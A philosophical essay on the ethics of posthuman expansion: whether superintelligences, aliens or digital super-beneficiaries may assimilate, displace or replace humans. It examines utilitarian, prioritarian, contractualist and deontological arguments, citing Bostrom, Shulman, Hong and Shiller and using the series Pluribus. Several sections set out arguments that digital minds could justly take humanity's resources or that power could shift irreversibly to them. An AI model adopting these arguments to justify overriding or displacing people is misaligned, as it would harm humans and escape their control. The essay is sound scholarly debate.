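# May more advanced beings assimilate or displace less advanced ones? The ethics of posthuman expansion

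## What the question asks

The ethics of posthuman expansion concerns what far more advanced beings may do to less advanced ones. The advanced party might be a superintelligence (a mind that outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task), an alien civilisation, or posthumans. Rueda (2022), in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, takes the term "posthuman" from transhumanists, who want to use technology to carry humanity beyond its present form. A posthuman would far exceed us in healthy lifespan, intellectual life and happiness, and would suffer little from ageing or common diseases. Philosophers have mostly approached the subject through thought experiments, but defenders of colonial conquest made many of the same claims about peoples they called "backward".

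Suppose a civilisation millions of years older than ours reaches Earth. Its members joined their minds into one long ago and report that they have been happy ever since. They offer to do the same for every human being, and they answer all questions honestly. They also say that in ten years they will assimilate anyone who has refused, because they are sure the refusers are mistaken.

The television series *Pluribus* (2025), created by Vince Gilligan, tells a similar story. A virus built from a signal from space joins nearly all of humanity into a single contented mind, but thirteen people are immune. The hive mind will not kill even a plant, and it can convert the immune only with stem cells that they must agree to give. When the heroine, Carol Sturka, refuses, it starts working on egg cells she froze years earlier. *The Benign Zombies of Pluribus*, by the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno for The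 Hastings Center, describes a bargain that ends war, violence, racism and sexism but also personal uniqueness.

### Assimilation, displacement, replacement

The visitors in the opening case propose mental absorption, the extreme form of assimilation, in which the stronger party merges individual minds into a larger one or rewrites them to match it. They could instead assimilate humans culturally, by opening schools, teaching their language and giving the best careers to humans who adopt their ways, until after a few generations nobody lives as humans used to. Each person would keep a separate mind, and many may have chosen freely at every step, but the population would cease to exist as a separate group. A way of life disappears in both cases, and in mental absorption the people who lived it may disappear too.

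Displacement means taking the land, resources or power that a population depends on, whether or not anyone dies. Visitors with no interest in our minds might still want the sunlight, the oceans or the metals in the Earth's crust. Humans would also be displaced if they kept their cities but no longer decided anything about them.

Replacement ends a population, by killing or by preventing births, and puts other beings in its place. It can happen without violence, and a population can do it to itself. Rueda considers a very slow version in which humans make heritable changes to their own genes until their descendants can no longer interbreed with unmodified people. He then asks whether humanity should bring about its own extinction to make way for a better successor species.

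The visitors could also leave us alone. They could still trade with us, teach anyone who asked, or even deflect an asteroid, so long as humans remained free to decline and to carry on as a separate group with enough to live on. The ten-year deadline needs a justification, rather than the offer to merge, because only the deadline is incompatible with leaving us alone.

### What "advanced" can mean

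People who call one civilisation more advanced than another may mean that it is more powerful, that it is more intelligent, that its members are capable of greater welfare, or that it is morally wiser. None of these implies any of the others. A people with ordinary minds might have enormous power because they inherited machines that nobody alive understands. A brilliant species living in an ocean, without fire or metal, might never build anything. Capacity for welfare depends at least partly on what a being can feel, and a dim animal could feel a great deal while a clever but unconscious computer felt nothing. A morally wise community might be weak, slow-witted and not especially happy.

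Even "more intelligent" may be too coarse. Kendra Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against linear models of intelligence, which rank minds along a single scale. If they are right, visitors could surpass us at most tasks and still fail at something a child finds easy.

The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that intelligence does not imply moral wisdom. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and a mind can use that skill for any end, including counting grains of sand. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple mind could not hold very complex goals, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis could be true even if there are objective moral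 facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, because a mind that is excellent at planning might lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

This claim is about which minds are possible, not which are likely. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. Neither claim shows that real visitors would be callous. Bostrom expects evolved aliens to share some familiar motives, such as avoiding injury and protecting offspring, though an artificial mind need share none of them. But he also lists loyalty to one's own group among the motives of a social species, which gives outsiders little reassurance. The visitors' arrival would be good evidence that they are powerful and intelligent, but only weak evidence of anything else.

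### How much the less advanced count, and in what way

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* says that if an animal has moral status, there is some reason to avoid its suffering for the animal's sake, whatever the consequences for others. Philosophers often call the status of an ordinary adult human "full". The encyclopedia's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* uses that word but explicitly leaves open whether a higher status is possible.

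The properties that philosophers usually cite as grounds of moral status, such as sentience or sophisticated thought, come in degrees. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* concludes that a theory must therefore justify how much of the property is enough. Human philosophers tend to set the threshold for full status at a level most humans meet. Beings with much richer minds could ask why it should not be set at a level that they meet and humans do not.

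Ethical theories also differ over how moral status protects those who have it. Consequentialism holds that whether an act is right depends only on how good its consequences are. Utilitarianism, one form of it, measures that good by well-being, so a utilitarian counts human interests but accepts that other interests may outweigh them. A side constraint is a limit on what one may do to someone that holds even when breaking it would produce more good. Earp (2025), in *Should we be afraid of consensus*, recalls a question from Dostoyevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*: would you torture a single creature if that would make humanity happy at last? A utilitarian who accepts that the torture would produce more well-being overall has to say yes, while someone who believes in a side constraint against torture can accept this and still say no. Earp, writing about *Pluribus*, holds that forcing the collective's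 desires on an individual is a harm in itself. That is weaker than a side constraint, since a consequentialist can count this harm and still find that other goods outweigh it.

Contractualists judge an act by the principles that would permit it, not by the total good it produces. The act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject those principles. A human who stands to lose her separate existence has a serious reason to reject a principle that lets stronger beings absorb weaker ones whenever they are confident that the result will be better. The visitors could object to a principle that requires them to ask and to accept a refusal, but all they seem to lose under it is some additional members. The test assumes that we can tell one objector from another, which is difficult with a merged mind because it might have one complaint or several billion. In his talk *Artificial Sentience and the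 Ethics of Connected Minds*, the philosopher Jeff Sebo raises the more general worry that new relations between minds could upset our highly individualistic ideas about what we owe to each other.

Whichever theory one prefers, facts about who is cleverer or who will win do not by themselves support a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. Any such conclusion also requires a premise about what is good, right or permissible, and in arguments for assimilation this premise is often unstated.

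### The case for assimilation

The visitors might argue, to begin with, that the world would contain more good:

1. If they absorbed or replaced us, the resources we now use would support more well-being.
2. Well-being adds up across beings and counts equally whoever has it.
3. No gentler course would do nearly as well.
4. An agent may do whatever produces the most good.

Only the welfare sense of "advanced" matters here, and the extreme case is the "utility monster", a being that turns resources into well-being so efficiently that it has a claim on everything. The favoured beings need not be intelligent. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, point out that a growing number of scientists think insects may be able to feel, and that some AI systems may soon. If sentience is what counts, humans could lose out to either. The argument supports replacing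 less advanced beings as much as absorbing them, because the total does not depend on whose well-being it is. Rueda formulates a related principle, the Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity, which requires enhancement to aim at a posthuman existence substantially more valuable than ours. He suggests that human extinction might be among those interests, then raises objections that lead him to call a full programme of posthuman evolution ethically flawed.

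The third premise is easy to overlook. A civilisation that can cross interstellar space can presumably choose from many uninhabited worlds, so one more planet would add little to its total.

A gentler argument appeals to our own good. Rowles (2025), reviewing *Pluribus*, quotes Zosia, the hive's companion to Carol: "if you saw someone drowning, would you throw them a life preserver?" Nobody would stop to seek agreement first, she adds. Her argument needs these premises:

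1. People would be better off inside the merged mind than they are now.
2. The people who enter it survive to enjoy the benefit.
3. A large enough benefit justifies doing to people what they have refused.

The drowning case lends little support to the third premise. Drowning people nearly always want to be rescued, so a rescuer can safely presume that they do, whereas Carol has said no. Earp disputes the first premise. He thinks happiness should follow from living well, and he cites the philosopher Robert Nozick's imagined machine, which would supply endless pleasant experiences but which many people would decline to enter. The argument also justifies less than the argument from total good. It cannot justify replacement, because people who no longer exist gain nothing from what comes after them. It also requires the visitors to be wise about human lives in particular, and their engineering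 does not show that they are.

The visitors might say instead that it will happen anyway:

1. Some stronger party will absorb or replace humanity sooner or later, whatever anyone does now.
2. Nobody does wrong by bringing about what would have happened in any case.

The first premise is a prediction, and the second has to justify drawing a moral conclusion from it. Rueda quotes the philosopher Allen Buchanan's remark that all species eventually go extinct, which is probably true. Every human being will also eventually die, but we do not think this permits anyone to kill, because dying earlier matters a great deal to those who would otherwise have lived longer.

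Finally, the visitors might claim that expansion requires it:

1. A civilisation that stops expanding will perish, or will fall far short of what it could have become.
2. It cannot expand without absorbing less advanced populations or taking what they depend on.
3. Its survival or its greatness justifies what it does to them.

An essay in Reactor, a science fiction magazine, finds this reasoning in *Pluribus*, where the hive plans a giant antenna to send its signal to other planets. The essay calls the hive "longtermist", meaning that it gives great moral weight to the far future, and compares it to technology billionaires who ask for sacrifices now for a hypothetical future in space. For most civilisations, the argument would justify displacement at most, not assimilation, because expansion takes room and materials but seldom requires other people's minds, whereas the hive grows by converting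 others.

### From a good outcome to a duty to submit

If one of these arguments succeeds, it matters which conclusions it establishes, because people often confuse three of them: that an outcome is good, that an agent may bring it about, and that the victims may not resist.

Someone could judge that a universe filled with the merged mind would be better than one with humans in it, and still deny that anybody may force the change. Similarly, a woman whose parents met in a refugee camp can be glad that she exists and still regard the war that drove them there as a crime. Anyone who accepts side constraints can hold both judgements, but consequentialists cannot do so for long, because on their view the goodness of the consequences determines whether an act is right.

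Whether someone may harm people is a separate question from whether those people must put up with it. In a well-known example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side-track where it will kill one workman. Many philosophers think the bystander may do so, as the lesser evil. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense*, the workman still keeps his right not to be killed. This is why the good achieved must greatly outweigh the harm, whereas a consequentialist would accept any net gain. It is also why many people think those harmed deserve compensation. Some philosophers go further and argue that the victims may fight back.

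Much of that dispute is about bombers. McMahan, in *Self-Defense Against Justified Threateners*, asks whether people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to harm may defend themselves against a bomber crew who act with moral justification. Stephen Shalom holds that a civilian near an ammunition factory may not kill the bomber whose justified raid will kill her. Steinhoff (2014), in *Shalom on the Impermissibility of Self-Defense against the Tactical Bomber*, finds this hard to believe and argues that Shalom's supporting examples are not analogous to the raid. The civilian's position does seem very different from that of a mugger who meets justified force from his victim, because the mugger brought the force on himself.

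The humans in the opening case are much more like the civilian, since they have attacked nobody. If Steinhoff is right, the visitors could be fully justified in absorbing the Earth and humans could still be justified in fighting them off. Bernard Williams's case of well-meaning aliens, in which he asks which side a human should take, raises the same issue. If Shalom is right, humans might have a duty to submit, but only if the visitors really were justified. Confidence that they were would not be enough. The comparison with the bomber also assumes that absorption is something like death. If people survive it, the visitors do them less harm, and the amount of force humans could justifiably use to prevent it would presumably be smaller.

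## The argument from greater total welfare

In 1974 Robert Nozick invented the utility monster as an objection to utilitarianism. Utilitarians normally have good reason to spread resources widely, because a person's tenth loaf of bread does less good than their first. But however much the monster has eaten, it gets more well-being from the next loaf than anyone else would, so total well-being is highest when the monster eats everything and everyone else starves. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) quotes Nozick's complaint that utilitarianism seems to require "that we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw".

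The philosopher Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine one life millions of times as worth living as the best human life, but he saw that a large enough number of lives could contain as much total well-being. Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could surpass us both in well-being per life and in number. They call any being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a "super-beneficiary", partly because the older term, "utility monster", is insulting. A super-beneficiary need not have higher moral status than a human. Even if each unit of its well-being counted the same as a unit of ours, its interests would outweigh ours because it would have more well-being at stake.

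### How a mind could get more from the same resources

Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways a digital mind could become a super-beneficiary. They assume that a suitably built AI could be conscious, which not everyone accepts.

The simplest route is copying, since anyone with enough hardware can duplicate software exactly. A digital population could therefore grow in a few years as much as a human one does in centuries. A copy also starts out as a complete adult mind, whereas a human takes nine months of pregnancy and many years of growing up. Copying multiplies the number of minds with a claim on resources until the hardware runs out, though it does not make any single mind happier. It is unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running in a second place. If it is the same person, a thousand copies might add much less to total welfare than a thousand different people.

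Digital minds may also need fewer resources than humans. They need no food, housing or medicine, and the price of computing has fallen enormously. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, providing 120 months of life instead of one. This advantage seems to me too familiar to dispute on philosophical grounds, since nearly everyone who gives digital minds any moral weight will agree that efficiency matters when resources are scarce.

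Computer chips operate millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might think thousands of times faster than a human and experience a thousand years in one calendar year. Doubling a mind's speed takes roughly twice the hardware, at least at first, and the same hardware could instead run two minds at ordinary speed. Speed therefore adds little to total welfare that copying would not, but it lets a mind that already exists have all the extra years. Not everyone agrees that a life that feels longer contains more well-being.

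The most speculative of the four is hedonic range, the span between the worst and the best that a mind can feel. Shulman and Bostrom argue that selection pressures favored making human pain more intense than pleasure. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having more offspring, while no single meal affects those chances nearly as much, since starving takes weeks. Engineers could ignore this history and build minds whose pleasures are at least as intense as our worst pain.

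Digital minds could also spend more of their time happy, or want things that are easy to provide, such as the existence of at least fourteen stars. They could want things more strongly than any human does, surpass us in friendship, knowledge and virtue, or be a more efficient size than a human mind. Some of these routes to greater welfare matter only on particular theories of well-being, but the conclusion holds if any one of them works. An alien civilisation that had moved into computers long ago might have taken several.

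Super-beneficiaries also pose a problem for people who reject utilitarianism. Suppose a state pays everyone an equal basic income, and millions of new digital citizens arrive each week. The payment soon falls below what a human needs to survive, though a digital mind can still live on it. If the state instead pays whoever benefits most, it will buy a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human. Equal votes would also give the newcomers control of the tax system. None of this violates anyone's rights, at least as most democracies now understand them.

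### Replacing one human at a time

In *Group prioritarianism*, Hong (2024) shows how hard it is to reject the utility monster argument once we grant that super-beneficiaries are possible. He supposes that the resources that sustain one happy human could sustain ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times the human's well-being. His principle of Beneficent Replacement holds that replacing any happy human with ten such beings makes the world better.

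Anyone who accepts this for one human has to accept it for all of them. Suppose we start with 100 humans and make the swap 100 times. If each swap is an improvement, and "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), then the last world, with 1,000 super-beneficiaries and no humans, is the best in the series. In the figures below, each human has one unit of well-being and each super-beneficiary has 100.

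| How the view measures value | 100 humans | 99 humans, 10 super-beneficiaries | 1,000 super-beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total well-being | 100 | 1,099 | 100,000 |
| Average well-being | 1 | about 10 | 100 |
| Sum of square roots (prioritarian) | 100 | 199 | 10,000 |

On the total view, each swap removes one unit of welfare and adds 1,000. It also raises the average, because it replaces a human who is among the worst off with newcomers who are among the best off.

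Prioritarians think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but they also count the creation of a happy being as a gain, and here that gain is always larger than the loss of the human replaced. One common version of prioritarianism takes the square root of each individual's well-being before adding up. A super-beneficiary then counts for 10 rather than 100, but ten of them replace each human, so each swap still replaces 1 with 100. Ignoring all well-being above the human maximum would not change the result, because each super-beneficiary would still count as much as the happiest possible human, and there would be ten of them in place of one.

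Critical-level utilitarians think a new life improves the world only if its well-being exceeds some threshold above zero. With these numbers, they could reject the swap only by setting the threshold above 111, which is higher than the well-being of the super-beneficiaries. Every life, human or otherwise, would then make the world worse, so they would have reason to prefer a world with nobody in it.

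### Killing people and not creating them

Hong's principle compares populations without specifying why the human is missing. She might be killed at forty to make room for the newcomers, or her parents might decide not to have her. If she would have lived happily to eighty, killing her removes forty happy years and not conceiving her removes eighty, so on the total view not conceiving her loses more well-being. Killing also causes fear and grief, which a utilitarian counts, but most people think it is wrong for further reasons.

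Person-affecting views explain the difference by holding that an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. Death is worse for the woman who dies, but a child who is never conceived does not exist and so cannot be worse off. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan is that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". If he is right, we have no reason to create super-beneficiaries for their own sake, and a strong reason not to kill anyone to make room for them.

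Hong acknowledges that a strict person-affecting view blocks Beneficent Replacement, but the view does not imply that gradual replacement would be bad. He shows that it cannot even treat worlds with different people as equally good. Suppose one world contains humans and a single super-beneficiary, and a second world is identical except that she is far happier. The second world is better because it is better for her, so the two cannot both be exactly as good as a world with only humans. A strict person-affecting theorist therefore has to call worlds with different people incomparable, and then has no grounds for objecting to a world from which humans have gradually disappeared.

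The strict view also has implausible implications for ordinary decisions about the future. In an example that Hong takes from Parfit, a generation can conserve its environment and have a well-being of 100, or exploit it and have 110. If it conserves, the people who come later will also have 100. If it exploits, different people will be born, and they will have only 50. Exploitation seems clearly worse, yet it is worse for nobody, since the people with 50 would not otherwise have existed. Many philosophers therefore adopt a weaker view, that effects on particular people matter a great deal but other things matter too. They can then condemn the exploitation, but they can no longer rule out that a world of super-beneficiaries would be better overall.

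Even the strict view protects humans only until the super-beneficiaries exist. After that, giving them our resources makes someone better off, and anyone who simply adds up the gains and losses of existing beings will favour them. The visitors in the opening case already exist. If they want the Earth in order to create more of their own kind, a person-affecting theorist can answer that beings who are never created lose nothing, but this answer does not apply if the visitors want to lengthen their own lives or run their own minds faster. The philosopher Nicholas Agar concludes that humans have a reason not to create beings with such strong claims.

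### Choosing to be the last generation

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues for replacing humans without killing them. He thinks that once we can design artificial creatures that have significantly better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently, we should engineer our own extinction and leave the planet's resources to them. He relies on the principle that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who will exist.

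Shiller defends the principle with the example of climate change. Most people think it would be wrong to keep heating the planet for our own modest gain, even though most of the people who suffer would not have existed had we chosen otherwise. Since the choice would not make those people worse off than they would have been, it seems to be wrong because we would be choosing a future with less well-being over one with more. Shiller argues that if this is a reason to avoid the worse future, it is equally a reason to choose the better one, which may not include humans.

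His conclusion is much milder than it first sounds. He rejects force and suicide, and expects humanity to end as people have artificial children instead of biological ones, or as each generation gets smaller. He would not stop anyone from having biological children. He leaves open whether we are obliged to replace ourselves, and claims only that it would be the "good and decent" thing to do. None of this supports the visitors' ten-year deadline. His programme also probably could not be completed without pressure, because some people in a population of billions would choose to have biological children.

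Shiller considers the objection that human imperfections give our lives their depth. He replies that we could build artificial creatures with imperfections too, so that they had obstacles worth overcoming. That seems right, but other objections do not depend on the quality of the successors' lives. One concerns the harm to the last humans. Samuel Scheffler has argued that much of what we care about now would lose its point if we knew that humanity was about to end. Shiller's principle applies only when the harm to us is comparatively small, and he expects the last generation to have their artificial progeny for company. Whether that company would be enough presumably depends on whether the last humans could see their progeny as carrying on what they cared about. Another objection, which Hong mentions but does not rely on, is that we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist rather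 than replace them with more valuable ones. Someone might object to replacing humanity for the same reason that they would not trade an old friend for a slightly better one.

These disputes stem from a disagreement about what would be bad about human extinction. Some philosophers think it would be bad only because of the deaths, suffering and fear involved in how it happened. They would see nothing to regret in the result if everyone freely chose to have no children. Others think the absence of humans afterwards would be a further loss, perhaps a far greater one. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest of conceivable crimes. A third group, including David Benatar, believes it would be better if there were no more people, though most of them condemn killing as a way to bring this about.

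Nearly everyone would condemn a violent replacement, but people disagree about a peaceful one. Sidgwick objects to childlessness because it would waste an enormous amount of future happiness. Super-beneficiaries would supply that happiness and more, so a utilitarian who is horrified by an empty universe may not object to their replacing us. The people most likely to still object are those who value particular human things, such as our languages, music or unfinished science, and doubt that the successors would keep them going.

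### Giving weight to groups

Hong wants to show that someone who cares only about well-being can still oppose replacement. He suggests that the well-being of groups matters, not only that of their individual members. Suppose we can either create a reserve in which 100 polar bears will each enjoy five units of well-being a year, or destroy their habitat to build a mall that will give 1,000 humans one extra unit each. The mall produces twice as much well-being, but many people would save the bears. Hong's explanation is that benefits count for more when they go to a worse-off group, though one could also say that biodiversity is valuable in itself.

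To see what follows for humans, let *x* be the percentage of all resources that goes to humans and *y* the percentage that goes to super-beneficiaries, so that *x* + *y* = 100. Ten super-beneficiaries with 100 times our well-being make that group 1,000 times as efficient as ours, so the two groups' well-being is *x* and 1000*y*. If we take the square root of each group's total, the value of the world is

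√(1000*y*) + √*x*.

At the best split, shifting a tiny amount from one group to the other makes no difference to total welfare. Giving humans slightly more adds welfare at the rate 1/(2√*x*), and giving super-beneficiaries slightly more adds it at the rate √1000/(2√*y*). Setting these equal gives *y* = 1000*x*. Since the shares add up to 100, humans get *x* = 100/1001, or about 0.1%.

The square root is only one way to give priority to worse-off groups. If we use the logarithm instead, the value of the world is ln(1000*y*) + ln *x*, which equals ln 1000 + ln *y* + ln *x*. The super-beneficiaries' efficiency now only adds a constant, so it doesn't affect the best split, which is fifty-fifty. Under the square root, humans get 0.1%. Hong does not claim to know which function is correct.

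With the square root, the view implies that humans should not be driven extinct but should lose 99.9% of everything. Some eight billion people would have to live on 0.1% of the Earth's land, an area about the size of Bangladesh. In the opening section's terms, this is displacement, and on Hong's assumptions it would count as a vast improvement.

The protection against extinction is also weak. The world's value is about 316.4 at the best split and about 316.2 with no humans, a difference of one part in 2,000. If keeping humans safe used more than 0.1% of resources on top of their share, the world's value would be higher without them.

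The result also depends on what counts as a group. If every individual is a group of one, the view becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if all thinking beings form a single group, it ranks outcomes as total utilitarianism does. Either way, it favours replacement. Hong suggests that a group is relevant when membership in it helps to explain large differences in well-being. Humans and super-beneficiaries would then be separate groups, but people whose surnames begin with K would not be a group of their own. He adds that groups can qualify in other ways, since we rightly treat a linguistic minority as a group even when its members are as well off as everyone else.

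But there may be many groups of super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to differ from each other more than a human differs from a cat. If there were 1,000 such groups, all equally efficient, the square root would cut the human share to about one millionth. The logarithm would divide resources equally among all 1,001 groups, which would bring the human share back down to 0.1%.

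Hong treats worlds with different groups in them as incomparable, so that no one can gain an advantage by creating extra groups. Otherwise, we could improve a society by mildly oppressing its bald members until they became a separate group. But his view also implies that forming a group through oppression does not make the world worse. It also does not prevent visitors from having this advantage if they arrive with their groups already formed.

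The view gives priority to the group with the lower total well-being, even if its members are better off individually. A small number of extremely happy beings can therefore have priority over a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living. Hong admits that this is awkward. If only a few thousand visitors came, and their combined well-being was less than that of eight billion humans, his view would give them priority over us.

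He replies to doubts about groups that we cannot identify the relevant ones without consulting our judgements about who should get what. That is a reasonable way to build a theory, but it makes the theory less useful in an argument with the visitors, who may judge that differences between minds don't matter and that the only relevant group includes both them and us.

### Copies and strangers

Another approach gives weight to variety without dividing beings into groups. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft essay on how to compare populations, observes that most theories consider only how well off beings are, not what their lives are like. On those theories, the best use of the universe is probably to copy the mind that produces happiness most efficiently as many times as possible. The essay proposes that each additional life or experience adds less value the more similar ones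 already exist, and that the total value similar ones can add has a limit. In its toy example, with nine kinds of experience, a world that endlessly repeats one kind can never reach a value of 6, while a varied world can approach 9.

This would give the visitors a reason not to replace an unusual human with ten more copies of a mind that already has billions. But it protects kinds of experience rather than people. If the visitors could have every experience humans have, including falling in love and riding a bicycle, and more intensely, we might have nothing to add.

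Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, claims to block replacement differently. He thinks a community should weight each being's well-being by how closely that being is connected to it through shared memories, relationships and projects. Beings that share the same part of the community's pattern split the weight given to that part, so a trillion strangers who share only general knowledge with us don't get a trillion times the weight of one. Hendrycks also derives the stronger result that adding these strangers makes things worse by the community's standards.

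That derivation assumes that the newcomers are worse off than the people already there. The change in value is proportional to the newcomers' well-being minus that of the existing people, so adding super-beneficiaries increases value. Full replacement can increase it too. If the existing community carries its whole pattern at a well-being of 1, the value is 1. If successors with a well-being of 100 carry a fraction *f* of the pattern, the value is 100*f*, which is greater than 1 whenever *f* is more than 1%. Minds that had learned our languages and read our books might well carry more than that. Hendrycks can therefore answer the case for a vast population of barely contented minds, but not the case for a utility monster.

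### A share of 0.01%

Shulman and Bostrom prefer a compromise. They compare three policies: humans get everything, super-beneficiaries get everything, or super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%. A total utilitarian should regard the split as about 99.99% as good as giving everything to the super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to create so much wealth that even a tiny share would far exceed what we have now, so humans might regard the split as more than 90% as good as keeping everything. Hong's square-root formula yields the same split if super-beneficiaries are 10,000 times as efficient as humans.

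The bargain looks attractive only if the super-beneficiaries can expand beyond Earth. A ten-thousandth of the stars in our galaxy would be at least ten million stars, but a ten-thousandth of the Earth's land would be a tenth of the area of Bangladesh.

Under this split, the visitors would give up only about one part in 10,000 to spare us. They would need to be extremely confident in total utilitarianism to think so small a gain worth the risk of destroying something they should have kept. Shulman and Bostrom recommend the split partly as a hedge against this kind of moral error, and partly because it respects disagreement and makes conflict less likely.

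A strict maximiser would still want the last 0.01%, and Shulman and Bostrom worry most about whether the arrangement would last. Both sides have reason to accept it before anyone knows who will end up in control, but afterwards one side may be able to take the rest. Humans would live among minds that outnumbered them and thought much faster, and every argument for giving those minds the first 99.99% would apply equally to what was left. One proposal is to ensure that most digital minds are happy and want to uphold the bargain, including when they design their successors, although this raises the question of whether engineered consent is worth anything.

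The bargain would also need limits on copying, or the digital population could grow until its members badly needed the human share. Shulman and Bostrom test whether such limits would be fair by imagining that people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. We would surely restrict how many babies each person could make, perhaps by requiring parents to put up enough money to support them. It may be fair to ask the same of digital minds. But a human government can enforce its rules on human parents, while limits on digital reproduction would last only as long as the digital majority chose to keep them.

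## Rights, and whether higher moral status overrides them

If the only justification for giving humans a 0.01% share is a calculation of the total, humans could lose that share if the calculation changed. People who believe in rights think each human has a claim that does not depend on the total.

In the usual illustration, a hospital case called Transplant, five people will die unless they get new organs, and their surgeon could save them all by killing one healthy patient and using that patient's organs. If nothing else depends on the choice, consequentialism requires the surgeon to kill the healthy patient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), deontologists judge choices by something other than their outcomes, and the most familiar kind hold that some choices are wrong however good the results. On their view, the surgeon may not kill one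 patient even to stop five other surgeons from killing one each.

Nozick's side constraints work in the same way. He argued that someone who endures the dentist for the sake of healthy teeth gets the benefit themselves. When a society sacrifices one member for the rest, that member loses and other people benefit, because the society is not a larger person who gains overall. A merged mind complicates this argument, since it might be a single being that accepts a loss in one part for the good of the whole. But humans who have not joined are not parts of it, and it has no more claim on Carol Sturka's mind than the surgeon has on the healthy patient's organs.

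Immanuel Kant held that we must treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". He based this duty on our capacity for reason, not on our species. *Analysis of the intrinsic value of life in the context of synthetic biology* infers that synthetic humans with rational capacities would have the same inherent worth as ordinary ones. By the same reasoning, we would have to respect the dignity of rational visitors, but their dignity would be no greater than ours.

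The ban on using people applies more clearly to assimilation than to displacement. A hive that needs human minds to grow is using them, whereas visitors who come to mine the Earth's metals do not need people. Some deontologists accept the doctrine of double effect, which forbids us to intend an evil such as killing the innocent but sometimes allows an act that causes deaths we foresee but do not intend, if enough good comes of it. The miners might have a better defence than the hive under that doctrine, although they would kill everyone and the hive might kill nobody. Other deontologists care about what an agent causes, whatever it intends, and would condemn the miners for killing us. Nozick would add that taking what people own violates their rights even if they survive.

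Contractualists reach a similar result by refusing to add up the complaints of different people. In an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a technician named Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. If enough people are watching, a utilitarian has to leave him there until the match ends. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint as serious as his. By the same reasoning, if a trillion contented digital minds would each gain a little from our absence, their combined gains could not outweigh one human's ruin.

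A single enormous mind's claim to our resources would be harder to reject. Suppose it would lose 1,000 units of well-being without them, while a human would lose 50 by giving them up. If whoever would lose more has the stronger complaint, the enormous mind's complaint prevails. A contractualist can reply that it also matters how badly off each would end up, since the human would have nothing while the enormous mind would only be less blissful than it might have been. This reply works only if the enormous mind can survive without our resources.

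### When enough is at stake

Few people think these constraints hold whatever the consequences. Someone who would not kill one person to save five might kill one to save a million. Tyler Cook explains that moderate deontology, also called threshold deontology, permits violating a constraint to prevent consequences that are bad enough to pass some threshold.

Beings with vast welfare could meet even a very high threshold for overriding rights. Suppose that nobody may take a life for a gain of less than a million lives' worth of well-being, which is stricter than most people's judgements. On Hong's figures, the resources that sustain one human could give super-beneficiaries 1,000 times as much well-being. Over one human lifetime of eighty years, replacing us would therefore gain 1,000 lives' worth for each person killed, which is well below the threshold. But the gain keeps growing for as long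 as the successors use the resources, while the number of people killed stays the same. After 1,000 lifetimes, or 80,000 years, the gain reaches a million lives' worth for each person killed. Subtracting the well-being of the humans who would have lived in the meantime barely changes the figure.

More generally, if the successors are *E* times as efficient as we are and the threshold is *T*, they pass it after *T*/*E* lifetimes. Raising the threshold a millionfold would delay this for 80 billion years, by which time the Sun will have died. But if the successors were also 1,000 times more efficient, they would need only 80 million years. Any finite threshold can be passed if there is no limit on how much of the successors' well-being may count against our rights.

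A threshold deontologist can deny that this sort of well-being counts toward the threshold at all. On Cook's definition, the threshold concerns preventing bad consequences, and visitors who would merely be happier with our planet are not preventing a catastrophe. Ordinary moral thinking gives this distinction some support. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, Agar contrasts supreme emergencies, where sacrificing someone prevents great harm, with supreme opportunities, where it would produce great benefits. We seem to allow the sacrifice of persons for other persons in some emergencies, but we keep strict rules on medical experiments even when breaking them might lead to wonderful treatments.

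Visitors whose star was about to explode would be in an emergency. If killing were permissible only when it saved at least a million lives for each life taken, they could kill eight billion humans only to save at least eight quadrillion of their own. They might argue, though, that each of their deaths would be a greater loss than one of ours.

Critics of threshold deontology, including Larry Alexander and Anthony Ellis, have raised the more basic worry that any particular threshold seems arbitrary. It is hard to see why saving a million lives could justify a killing if saving 999,999 could not. A deontologist troubled by this can return to absolute constraints, which would protect us completely from the visitors but would also forbid us to kill one innocent person to save everybody else on Earth.

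### What might stand above people

The visitors could accept everything deontologists say about rights and still deny that humans have the relevant ones against them. We keep sheep for food and breed mice for laboratories, and we don't usually think that a sheep's refusal determines whether we may use it. Perhaps humans have the same moral standing relative to the visitors that sheep have relative to us.

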